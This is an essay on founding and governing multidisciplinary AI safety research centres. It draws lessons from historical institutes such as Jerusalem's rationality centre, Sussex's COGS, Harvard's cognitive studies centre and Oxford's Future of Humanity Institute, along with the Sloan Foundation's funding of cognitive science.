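According to ISRAEL21c's *Maximizing gains with expert games*, Yoram Ben-Porat, an economist and the president of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, convened a committee in 1991 to found the centre. He chose the mathematician Robert Aumann, the philosopher of science Itamar Pitowsky, and the economists Motty Perry and Menahem Yaari. Aumann recalled that Ben-Porat had noticed people in different fields moving towards the study of optimal decisions, so the president's task was to connect existing research.

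The Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality has members from eleven departments in six schools and four faculties, according to its *History*. The *History* defines rationality broadly, as the process by which people, groups, firms and even plants choose the path of greatest benefit. Researchers usually study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each participant's best action depends on what the others do.

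Game theory can connect such different subjects because its central idea doesn't depend on who is choosing. A set of choices s* is an equilibrium if no participant i could do better by changing only its own choice:

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every alternative sᵢ

Here s₋ᵢ* stands for everyone else's choices and uᵢ for how well participant i does. An economist can let u be a firm's profit. For a biologist, u might be the number of offspring a flower has, and the flower's "choice" might be the length of its nectar tube, which is fixed by its genes. The condition is the same even though the flower doesn't calculate anything, so a theorem about one case may apply to the other.

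The centre left its members in their own departments and gave them reasons to meet. ISRAEL21c reports that scholars from thirteen departments at one time gathered every other Friday. Sergiu Hart, the first director, argues that such meetings improve the research. When a game theorist explains a result to an intelligent biologist, the biologist may question an assumption that no other game theorist would, and the assumption may turn out to be wrong.

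The common mathematics didn't settle the members' disagreements. Aumann has grave doubts about much of behavioural economics, which often tests decision-making in laboratories, because he thinks people behave differently in artificial situations. Yet Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist, headed the centre from 2001 to 2005. She wrote her doctorate with Amos Tversky, according to the Fields Institute's *About the Speaker*. Tversky's experiments on errors of judgement are among the best-known evidence against the assumption that people decide rationally. An AI safety centre could accommodate similar disagreements, such as one between a theorist who assumes a reliable judge and a psychologist who doubts that one exists.

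The Center began taking students much later than Sussex did. Its *Graduate Program* started in 2006, in cooperation with the members' departments. Each student had to register with one of those departments, meet all its requirements and complete 15 further units on rationality. Students also needed calculus, linear algebra, statistics and a course in game theory, though they could complete some of this after joining. A psychology student would therefore leave with a psychology degree, which protected her prospects in that field, but she had to do extra work to get the multidisciplinary training.

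The centre relaunched the programme for 2024–25 as a Society of Fellows. According to the centre's *About the Program*, students commit to spend every Sunday there from 8.30 to 3.30. They take a joint course in the morning, have lunch with members and attend seminars in the afternoon. In return they receive shared office space and 2,500 shekels a month on top of any other fellowship. The course ends with an interdisciplinary research project and carries six credits, which don't count towards any degree.

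A course in game theory is no longer a prerequisite, although the other mathematics still is. The joint course covers how different disciplines model and measure social phenomena. This common language is looser than the one the centre had in 2006 and easier for a sociologist or political scientist to adopt.

The centre's *Interdisciplinary Research Clusters* let faculty try out a collaboration without a long commitment. In each cluster, three to six academics from at least two disciplines work together for a semester. The 2025–26 cluster, on holding technology companies accountable, has three members and meets every Wednesday. Its leader, Ido Sivan-Sevilla, has a post that connects computer science with public policy. The clusters also let the centre take up a new subject without hiring a new department.

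The centre's own contribution is harder to establish. ISRAEL21c's article, from about 2009, credits its 42 members with more than 500 research reports over 18 years. That is about two reports per member every three years if membership was constant, and established professors would have written many of them anyway. A better example is the work of Yosef Zohar, then a doctoral candidate, who had spent five years fighting a wrongful murder charge and refused to plea-bargain. At the centre he used game theory to study whether plea bargaining leads to unjust and inefficient outcomes, a project that draws on both law and mathematics.

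The centre survived the "severe funding shortages" mentioned in the same article and was still hosting new research groups in 2025–26. The members' departments paid their salaries, which must have helped, because a shortage could reduce events and fellowships without the professors losing their jobs.

### Where to put the appointments

Jerusalem's record suggests leaving appointments with departments, but this protects researchers more than the institution. Harvard did much the same, and its centre closed after twelve years. When the centre opened, The Harvard Crimson's *Psychological Center Seeks Financial Aid* (1960) reported grants of $125,000 from Carnegie and $20,000 from Ford. The university was to provide the main support by paying professors' salaries, giving further money and supplying a building. Professors with university salaries can carry on working when a centre closes, which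 makes it easier to close.

A joint appointment should give a researcher a secure place in two disciplines, but both have to agree to it. *Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007) describes how Jerome Bruner failed to get an appointment in Harvard's sociology department in 1945. Leading psychologists and some of the sociology department's voting members supported him, but two sociologists blocked him because they thought his interests and methods were too far from their own. Fifteen years later he co-founded one of the best-known centres in cognitive science, so the department's judgement of his value to sociology was a poor guide to his value to a mixed institution.

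Sussex avoided this difficulty because COGS could appoint people itself. The disadvantage was that the school had no separate departments to rely on when the university reorganised. Many of its computing and AI staff continued in a new informatics department, but the school's power to hire philosophers and psychologists alongside them was lost.

The Santa Fe Institute doesn't fit either pattern. It is independent of any university, has a small resident faculty without tenure, and has survived for more than 40 years. But most of the people associated with it are external faculty who keep posts at universities or laboratories elsewhere, so the institute relies on those employers to provide their careers. AI safety institutes can use the same method for psychologists and economists, who already have university departments. It would work less well for someone trained between disciplines with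 no department to return to.

### What a teaching programme adds

Sussex had a reason to employ a mixed staff year after year because new undergraduates needed teaching every autumn, whereas a three-year grant ends. Teaching also produces researchers who don't have to learn the second discipline in mid-career. Husbands and O'Shea name three of the neuroscience and robotics centre's earliest doctoral graduates who later became established academics at Sussex. One of them, Anil Seth, went on to co-direct a centre for the study of consciousness.

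Stanford offers some support for this idea. CSLI's researchers came together to work on a large research programme on language and information. In 1986, Stanford started a degree in Symbolic Systems that combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. It still teaches the degree, long after CSLI's original funder stopped making grants.

However, Santa Fe has never awarded degrees, and the Jerusalem centre ran for about 15 years before it started its graduate programme. Teaching did not save COGS as a school, because the university could keep the courses and move the people. A degree programme can therefore help a subject last without preserving the institution that created it.

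A centre can train people without offering its own degree, as Harvard's did. In a tribute to Bruner published by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Dan Slobin recalls that his supervisor involved him in the new centre immediately, and that its thinkers and teachers became his guides. According to *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Harvard University's description of an exhibition on the period, the centre's alumni founded cognitive science programmes all over the world. That is probably overstated, but even a few such programmes would be a major achievement for a centre that lasted only twelve years.

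An AI safety founder who expects important decisions within five years has less reason to start by offering an undergraduate degree. The degree would take a year or two to approve and at least three more to produce graduates, who would still need research training. Doctoral students who spend one day a week at a centre, as they do in Jerusalem, can contribute to a project in their first year.

### Whether a centre can outlast its founders

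Harvard seems to be the clearest case of dependence on founders. Miller left in the late 1960s. Bruner moved to Oxford in 1972, according to the Harvard University Department of Psychology's *Jerome Bruner*, and the centre closed that year. The timing doesn't prove that his departure caused the closure. Cohen-Cole found that, several years after the centre opened, its researchers went from sharing ideas and methods to working in parallel. If they no longer needed one another, they may have had little reason to keep the centre going, whoever was in charge.

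Sussex is a less clear case. Sloman wrote that COGS would never have existed without Clowes's early inspiration. But *Experiencing Computation* (Sloman 1981) records that Clowes died in April 1981, and the programme became a school after that. Sloman took up a chair in Birmingham in 1991, according to Conscious Robots' *Aaron Sloman*, and the school continued for another decade. Clowes may have been indispensable in 1974, but by 1981 other people could run the programme.

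Edinburgh lost all three of its best-known founders. In 1966 Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied vision, founded a department of machine intelligence and perception. Researchers there built Freddy, a robot that could pick the parts of a toy out of a heap and assemble them. Gregory left in 1970. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council sharply criticised AI research, especially robotics, and the university reorganised its groups the following year. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and Michie left in the 1980s.

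The study of AI continued at Edinburgh despite all this. By the time Michie left, the university had a department of artificial intelligence with students and permanent posts. The School of Epistemics, which had linked AI with linguistics, philosophy and psychology, became a centre for cognitive science. In 1998 the university merged the department and the centre with computer science to form the School of Informatics. It is debatable whether this counts as one institution surviving, since the name, the leaders and the organisation had all changed, but work on both AI and language had continued.

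The Jerusalem centre lost its initiator almost at once, when Ben-Porat died in 1992. Leadership has since passed between disciplines. Hart, director until 1998 according to Academia Europaea's *Sergiu Hart*, is both an economist and a mathematician, and Bar-Hillel is a psychologist. A computer scientist, Noam Nisan, chairs the current academic committee, whose members come from economics, law, political science, business and communication. Passing the leadership around also makes it harder for one discipline to treat the centre as its own.

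A founder can imitate part of this early on by sharing the leadership with someone from another discipline. Having two directors isn't enough by itself. Harvard's centre had two, both psychologists, and if they had trained in different fields, a second department might have had a reason to keep it open.

### Whether the disciplines need a formal language

People from different disciplines worked together on programming at Sussex and on game theory in Jerusalem. At Santa Fe, they have often worked on computer simulations. In the institute's artificial stock market, developed around 1990, the traders are small programs that keep the forecasting rules that work and replace the ones that don't. Prices stay close to those of standard economic theory when the traders replace rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appear when they replace them quickly. An economist and a computer scientist can examine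 the same model, one to judge whether the market is realistic and the other to judge whether the traders are learning properly.

Stanford's experience is a warning against relying too heavily on one theory. Many of CSLI's founders worked on situation semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence is a relation between the situation where someone says it and the situation it describes. "It's raining here" has the same meaning in Edinburgh and Jerusalem but describes different weather. The theory was meant to give logicians, linguists and computer scientists a common account of information. It later lost much of its following, and a centre that had admitted only its supporters would have struggled. CSLI continued with other approaches to grammar, meaning and computing.

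The Harvard centre worked without a single formal language. Its visitors included the linguist Noam Chomsky, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who are very unlikely to have agreed on one. Cohen-Cole argues that in the early years researchers there traded research tools instead. Chomsky, for example, had a mathematical way of describing grammars, and Miller wanted to know how people learn and use language. They wrote together about formal models of language users, and Miller ran experiments on how people learn the rules of artificial languages.

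This exchange of tools came first, and the parallel work followed once research was well under way. Cohen-Cole describes this as a change from an interdisciplinary culture to a multidisciplinary one. The change may not have been a failure, since a psychologist who has learned how to describe a grammar can do experiments for years without further help from the linguist. But a good start doesn't guarantee continuing collaboration, and a founder who wants it may have to bring in new problems that nobody can solve with the tools they already have.

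Requiring a formal language also affects who is comfortable in an institution. The Jerusalem programme's mathematics requirement would discourage some historians and anthropologists. It evidently doesn't exclude everyone who studies people, since the centre listed seven psychologists among its members in August 2025, but psychologists learn statistics as part of their training. AI safety would face a similar choice if it required all its researchers to program. The experimental psychologist in a debate project could probably manage, while a philosopher who works on what people would want after careful reflection might have little use for programming.

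### The problem of judging from survivors

All six centres are famous, so a founder can't infer from them how often mixed centres succeed. Studying only famous centres can also make a useless feature look valuable. Imagine 100 centres that do equally good research, 50 of which teach students. Suppose historians later hear of 60% of the teaching centres but only 20% of the others, because former students mention their old centre in memoirs and lectures. Then 30 of the 40 centres they knew of would have taught students, even though teaching made no difference to the research.

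The sources make the problem worse because much of the Sussex story comes from tributes to Clowes and Boden, and colleagues writing an obituary don't list a programme's failed projects or the applicants it rejected. Founders' accounts also tend to make decisions look more deliberate than they were. Maynard Smith's joke about Clowes and Sutherland is valuable partly because a more official history would probably have left it out.

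A centre's famous members may also owe their fame to work they did before joining. According to the Harvard exhibition, the turning point for the study of the mind was 1956, four years before the centre opened. That year Miller published his paper on the limits of short-term memory, Bruner a book on thinking, and Chomsky his comparison of three models of language. Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, but he had published his best-known work, on repeated games, decades before the Jerusalem centre existed. These achievements can't be credited to the centres, though they help explain why people wanted to join.

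Harvard's Department of Social Relations, opened in 1946, is a better test because it had most of the advantages that the famous centres suggest a founder should seek. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Murray, and the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn brought parts of their disciplines into one department. It made appointments and taught students, and the Carnegie Corporation supported its research laboratory.

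It also had an ambitious plan for a common language for the social sciences, which Cohen-Cole traces to a 1941 Harvard paper on the subject. In 1951 Parsons and his colleagues published a general theory of action, which described everything people do in terms of how they orient themselves to a situation. The theory treated personality, society and culture as three connected systems, so that psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists would be studying parts of one subject.

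Few researchers outside Parsons's circle used the theory in joint work, and the disciplines went on training and judging people separately. The sociologists formed their own department again in 1970, and the joint department ended soon afterwards. After 25 years, Harvard had produced little of the unified science that the department was meant to create. One likely reason is that Parsons's categories could describe almost any behaviour, so it was much harder to find a result that would prove his scheme wrong than to see that a program at Sussex had failed to recognise a cup.

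Even so, the department was no complete failure. It trained the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, among others, and Bruner was a professor there before he and Miller founded their centre. Anyone who judged it by its people would come to a different verdict from someone who judged it by its theory. (Researchers have a similar dispute about whether cognitive science itself succeeded.)

Worse failures are hard to find because they leave few records. Nobody is likely to write the history of a centre that hires four people, runs a seminar for three years and closes when its grant ends. A fairer study would follow every institution on a complete list made before anyone knew the results, such as all the universities funded by the Sloan Foundation's cognitive science programme. Until someone does this for several programmes, the famous cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually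 happens.

### Which form to start with

The main reasons to start with the Jerusalem form in AI safety are that it is quick and that little is lost if it fails. In the debate project, for example, a complexity theorist, a psychologist and a machine learning researcher could meet every week for a semester without changing jobs. Their first task would be to agree on a testable assumption about human judges. If they couldn't find one, they would have lost a few months of part-time work, without having set up an institute that then had to be closed.

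Weekly meetings won't be enough once the project has to train AI debaters and test them on hundreds of people. Someone has to run the models, recruit the participants and notice when an experiment goes wrong. The Sussex neuroscience and robotics centre is a better model for this work. It had money for about three years, its own working space, and staff it shared with established groups. A founder could hire two or three full-time researchers in this way while the senior members stayed in their departments.

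A full school or department makes sense later, if the work produces a steady demand for people no existing department would hire and the university is willing to let the school judge candidates by its own standards. Where each discipline guards its own appointments, a founder may spend years negotiating for such a school, and the psychologist and the theorist could have finished their first experiments in that time.

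## Finding a host and governing the institution

A few researchers can meet without a host, but a centre with employees needs a legal entity to sign their contracts and hold its money. A centre inside a university usually isn't a legal entity, so the university employs its staff and receives its grants. A host can therefore stop a centre's work without objecting to any of its research. The best-documented example is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the first academic institutes to work on AI safety.

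### Nineteen years at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote the fullest account of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

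FHI belonged to two parts of the university. It received its money through the Oxford Martin School, which worked across faculties and wanted research that could influence policy. The Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom already worked, hosted it. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and its three salaried researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. They also did some work mainly to bring in money.

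FHI found it much easier to raise money after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation that funded the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

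The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A change in funding may also have weakened it inside Oxford. Until 2016, about 60% of its money had come from the Martin School, which was part of the university and could advocate for it there. An American foundation could give more but had no say in Oxford's committees.

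In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, though Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university, so it isn't clear who made the decision. The faculty allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. That year the institute also lost the ability to update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

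### Competing explanations

Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. FHI needed that many emails before it could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

For a multidisciplinary institution, the restrictions on hiring did more damage than the emails. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that the system favoured people with conventional academic careers, which in practice kept FHI from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a longer version of his article, Ough (2025) reports a former team member's claim that the institute once lost a new recruit because the faculty was too slow.

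FHI's employment policy made it more vulnerable to a hiring freeze. Because dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, Bostrom hired people for two or three years and kept those who fitted in. Sandberg roughly estimates that 30% were offered an extension. The policy let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant FHI had to recruit constantly. If an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts and 30% stay on, 12 remain after three years, and the director has to hire 28 to keep it the same size. If the host forbids hiring, the institute shrinks by 70%. FHI declined less regularly, since contracts varied and the faculty made exceptions, but it shrank for the same reason.

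Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly at fault. He thinks it badly handled the change from an informal group, where four people can decide things over lunch, to an organization of 40, which needs managers. It also invested too little in its relationship with the faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

Critics close to the institute put this more strongly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough describes the faculty's irritation at staff who used the wrong email program or travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Each lapse seems minor on its own, but a small office that keeps having to fix a large institute's mistakes will probably be slow to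 do it favours.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research before the institute's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom believes it set the institute back by about a year. The magazine that published Ough's article takes money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, but Ough reports the complaints against the institute in some detail and asked the university and the faculty's chair for their side. The chair declined to comment.

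Oxford has explained very little. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that the faculty's reasons for the freeze were not public. An online discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, reproduces a statement in which the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team. Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

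Many people outside Oxford connect the closure with a scandal about Bostrom. In January 2023 he published an apology for a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Critics such as the writer Émile Torres took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, was rooted in eugenics. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

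FHI had another embarrassing connection, to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In the summer of 2022, some of its staff travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where he was planning large donations to longtermist causes. His business collapsed that autumn, and it turned out that he had defrauded his customers.

Neither the email nor Bankman-Fried's collapse can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public and well before the collapse. Both could still have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts in late 2023, whatever it told Bostrom. The pandemic might explain a pause in hiring in 2020, but it is a poor explanation for a freeze that lasted for years and also covered fundraising.

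Sandberg writes that much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring. This fits the reason Bostrom heard from the university, and it is one point on which Oxford and FHI agree. A philosophy faculty with few administrators would have struggled to run an institute of 40 people even if everyone had been on good terms, though this doesn't show that the faculty wanted FHI to survive.

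### How other centres arranged it

Five related institutions have had quite different hosts and fates.

| Institution | Host | Who employs the senior researchers | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | The university | Closed since April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | The university | Closed since the end of July 2025 |
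| Cambridge's two centres on existential risk and AI | The School of Arts and Humanities, through a joint institute | The university | Open, with new heads |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | The University of California, Berkeley | Departments at Berkeley and other universities | Open |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | None since 2021 | The centre itself | Open and growing |

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) shows that academic respectability is not enough. At GPI, philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. According to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, the institute began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Ough describes it as comparable to FHI but more academically legible, and says it survived the faculty's bureaucracy. Its researchers published in leading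 philosophy and economics journals, and it placed economists from its training programme at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) nevertheless closed about 15 months after FHI. GPI's farewell page gives no reason. The cause may have been money, leadership or the host, so a founder can't treat the closure as further evidence against Oxford. It does weaken the idea that FHI would have stayed open if it had published more conventional papers.

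The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is closer to FHI in subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set it up in 2012 and became its founding executive director, but its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the effects of AI, followed in 2016.

In November 2023, around the time Oxford's philosophers decided not to renew FHI's contracts, Cambridge brought the two centres together with a third that develops AI systems. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes the resulting Institute for Technology and Humanity as part of the School of Arts and Humanities. A school at Cambridge contains several faculties, so the centres depend less on the goodwill of one discipline than FHI did. CFI also teaches master's courses.

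The centres have kept their own names and directors. In 2023 CSER's director was Matthew Connelly, a historian. By May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* listed Sonja Amadae in that job and Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director, among 53 people. The institute still listed all three centres in June, so CSER has continued through at least one change of director. CSER also has a post in its own subject. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists an assistant professor in global risk and resilience. A researcher trained between disciplines could hold such a post without having to persuade an older department to hire them.

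Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) relies on faculty who hold their appointments elsewhere, much as the rationality centre in Jerusalem does. In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* page listed ten faculty members, eight computer scientists and two psychologists. Several worked at other universities, including Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. The list may be out of date, because one entry still described a move in July 2018 as a future event. If CHAI closed, its postdoctoral researchers would not have the protection that its professors get from their appointments elsewhere.

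CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, once chaired the department where he is a professor. Most founders won't have that advantage, but they can recruit a senior member of the host institution who already knows how its committees work to join the leadership. CHAI also has an executive director, so in principle Russell doesn't have to run the centre day to day. Some of its support comes through a separate organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which employs Russell's assistant at CHAI.

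GPI also used an outside body, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's operating costs, through Oxford and the foundation. An outside body can buy equipment or hire an engineer in days when the university would take months. But colleagues with different employers may have different pay, rules and protections. For example, after FHI moved into a building shared with independent non-profits, its members were not allowed to use the nap room because they worked for the university.

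A centre can also leave its university. FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025 and ran groups in London and Washington. Independence, which the Santa Fe Institute also chose, suits an organisation whose fellows go on to work in companies and governments. It is harder for one that needs to offer degrees or academic titles. FHI's senior staff also considered leaving Oxford, but they valued the connection and never left.

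### Who approves hires

A hosting agreement sets out what the host will provide and which decisions it will keep. The terms below are lessons from these cases, not clauses from a standard contract, and a university's lawyers may object to some of them.

If the host's discipline has a majority on the appointment panel, a computer science faculty will tend to choose psychologists who resemble computer scientists, and a philosophy faculty may choose no psychologists. The founder should ask for at least half of the panel to come from the discipline of the post. For senior hires, a second department should agree in advance to consider giving the person an appointment. This guards against the problem Sandberg describes at FHI, which had the money for people from other disciplines but no faculty to put them in.

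The host should also agree to answer within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, so that good candidates don't take other jobs while they wait. It also helps if the host agrees in advance that the centre may employ up to, say, 12 people, because the centre then needs approval only for the choice of person.

Universities sometimes have to stop hiring, and no host will give up that right. But the founder can ask the host to give written reasons for any freeze aimed only at the centre, and to end it after six months unless an independent review supports it. The freeze should not apply to contract renewals, or a centre with short contracts will shrink in the way described above. The freeze at FHI had no such limit, and the institute shrank for years without a public explanation.

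### Who may raise money, and who keeps it

A ban on fundraising can close a centre even if its research is going well. Early in the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it worldwide and a donor offered to pay, but according to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The extension never happened. Before signing, the founder should find out whether grants can pay for contractors, how long approval takes, and whether an outside body may receive the money if the university can't.

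A host needs some control over whose money a centre takes, as Bankman-Fried's fraud shows. A reasonable compromise is a list of funders that the centre may approach freely, with a deadline for the host to accept or refuse anyone else. The centre would then know which donations it could accept, and the host could still turn down money that might embarrass it.

Part of each grant should pay for an administrator who works on the centre's hiring and accounts. FHI had a very large grant but was in a faculty without enough administrators to spend it. The founder and the host should agree how soon after an award the money will be available, since staff can't start work while an approval is stuck between two offices. That agreement also makes it harder for the host to say later that it has no capacity.

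If a centre is not a legal entity, its reserves probably belong to the university, even if the researchers assume otherwise. The donor, the host and the founder should agree in a separate written clause whether unspent money would follow the team to a new host, return to the donor or stay where it is. Otherwise a centre can have millions in its account that it can neither spend nor take with it if it leaves.

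Some of the reserve should be set aside for closing the centre properly. Twelve staff who cost £6,000 a month each would need £648,000 for nine months' notice:

12 × £6,000 × 9 = £648,000

The reserve gives a doctoral student time to find another supervisor and lets a psychologist finish an experiment already under way, though some donors will object to leaving so much money idle. The host should promise not to use the money for anything else.

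### Who reviews the centre

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. If a single faculty reviews a multidisciplinary centre, it will probably apply its own standard. It might then give a complexity theorist credit for a proof about AI debate, but give much less to the psychologist whose experiment showed that the proof relied on a false assumption.

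The founder and host should choose reviewers from each of the centre's main disciplines, with at least one from outside the university, and agree on the criteria before the work begins. The third year is a sensible time for a first review, because by then the centre has results to show and its staff still have time to correct mistakes. The host should publish the conclusions and give a year's notice if it decides to close the centre.

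A written review also protects a centre when the host's leadership changes. Several FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. Bostrom may have had an informal understanding with earlier chairs, but a new one would have had no obligation to keep it. A favourable report by outside experts is harder for a new chair to set aside than an informal understanding.

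Reviews can also lead to the closure of centres that should close. Sandberg himself sees a risk that organisations lose their purpose and keep using resources that others could use better. A founder who wants protection from arbitrary closure has to accept that a fair panel might still recommend closing the centre.

### What happens when the founder leaves

During Bostrom's suspension in 2023, Oxford did not allow him to contact his colleagues or work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but Ough was told that the university refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. So while its future was in doubt, FHI went for months without anyone who could negotiate for it.

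A deputy with written authority would have prevented this. The agreement should let the deputy approve spending and represent the centre to the host whenever the director is away for more than a few weeks, whether through illness, a sabbatical or an investigation. The deputy should preferably come from another discipline. The founder and host should also decide who will choose the next director. If the host's own department makes the choice alone, it can turn a multidisciplinary centre into a single-discipline one by appointing one of its own members.

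Supervision can depend on the founder as well. CHAI lists seven research fellows, and Russell mentors or works with five of them. This is normal for a successful professor, but each fellow would be safer with a second supervisor who could take over. If the two supervisors came from different disciplines, the arrangement would also serve the centre's multidisciplinary purpose.

Administrators can be just as hard to replace. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles at FHI, sometimes worked 22-hour days before she left in June 2022. The faculty then lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Near the end of FHI's existence, its senior staff considered making Bostrom director of research and having a chief executive manage the institute. This would have been easier when FHI had 15 people than during a crisis. The founder and host of a new centre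 could therefore agree to appoint a manager once it reaches a certain size.

Finally, the founder should ask for the right to move the centre to another willing host, and should settle beforehand who would keep the centre's name, data and website. FHI's staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges and talked to the physics faculty about a transfer, but none of these plans worked. Staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, though Ough offers no proof.

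A founder has the most bargaining power before signing, especially if a donor will make a grant conditional on these terms. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy only after relations had deteriorated, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. If a university refuses such terms at the start, the researchers can continue as a working group while the founder looks for another host.

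## Paying for research across disciplines

A funder that wants several disciplines to work on one problem can pay for a centre, for individual researchers or for separate projects. The Sloan Foundation, a private philanthropy in New York, funded all three for cognitive science in the late 1970s and 1980s. Its programme is probably the closest precedent for what AI safety funders are now trying to do.

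### The Sloan programme in cognitive science

Sloan had just finished a programme in neuroscience, and its officers wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. In 1977 they started a programme in cognitive science, which they expected to last five to seven years and cost up to $15 million. Researchers in several disciplines already had reason to want it, because they had found that some of their problems depended on problems that traditionally belonged to other disciplines (Miller, 2003, *The cognitive revolution*). Miller, who had co-founded the Harvard centre, helped to make the case for the programme.

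The foundation began with small grants to many universities and later gave large ones to a few, including MIT and Berkeley. According to Miller, the universities had to use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Small first grants let a funder see which groups work together before it commits much money. But a university with strong groups in several fields has an advantage in the first round, and winning that round gives it another advantage in the second.

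The University of California, San Diego, used some of its Sloan money for postdoctoral fellowships. One fellow was Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied experimental psychology and then AI. He worked there with the psychologist David Rumelhart, and in 1986 they and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a way of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors. Developers still train nearly all large AI models this way. Nobody could have predicted that result in a grant application in 1978, but a funder could have seen that a psychologist and an AI researcher had a common interest and needed time together.

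Sloan also asked a committee to describe the new field. In its 1978 report, the committee drew six disciplines as the corners of a hexagon: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. It drew lines between the 11 pairs, out of 15 possible, that it thought already had an established area of joint research, such as psycholinguistics between psychology and linguistics. It also proposed that the field's common aim should be to discover how the mind represents and computes things and how the brain carries this out.

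Most of the researchers who read the report disliked it, and the foundation did not publish it. Readers tended to judge it from their own discipline, and because the committee had tried to include everybody, nearly everyone could find their own work treated too briefly. Researchers also disagreed about what they were studying. An anthropologist who studied how a community classifies plants, for example, might not accept that her subject was computation in the brain.

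The programme continued without an agreed definition, which suggests that a founder doesn't need a manifesto. Drawing the hexagon is still a useful exercise. For AI debate, someone could draw the line between complexity theory and psychology and try to name one finished piece of joint work that belongs on it. If there isn't one, the first grant could fund it.

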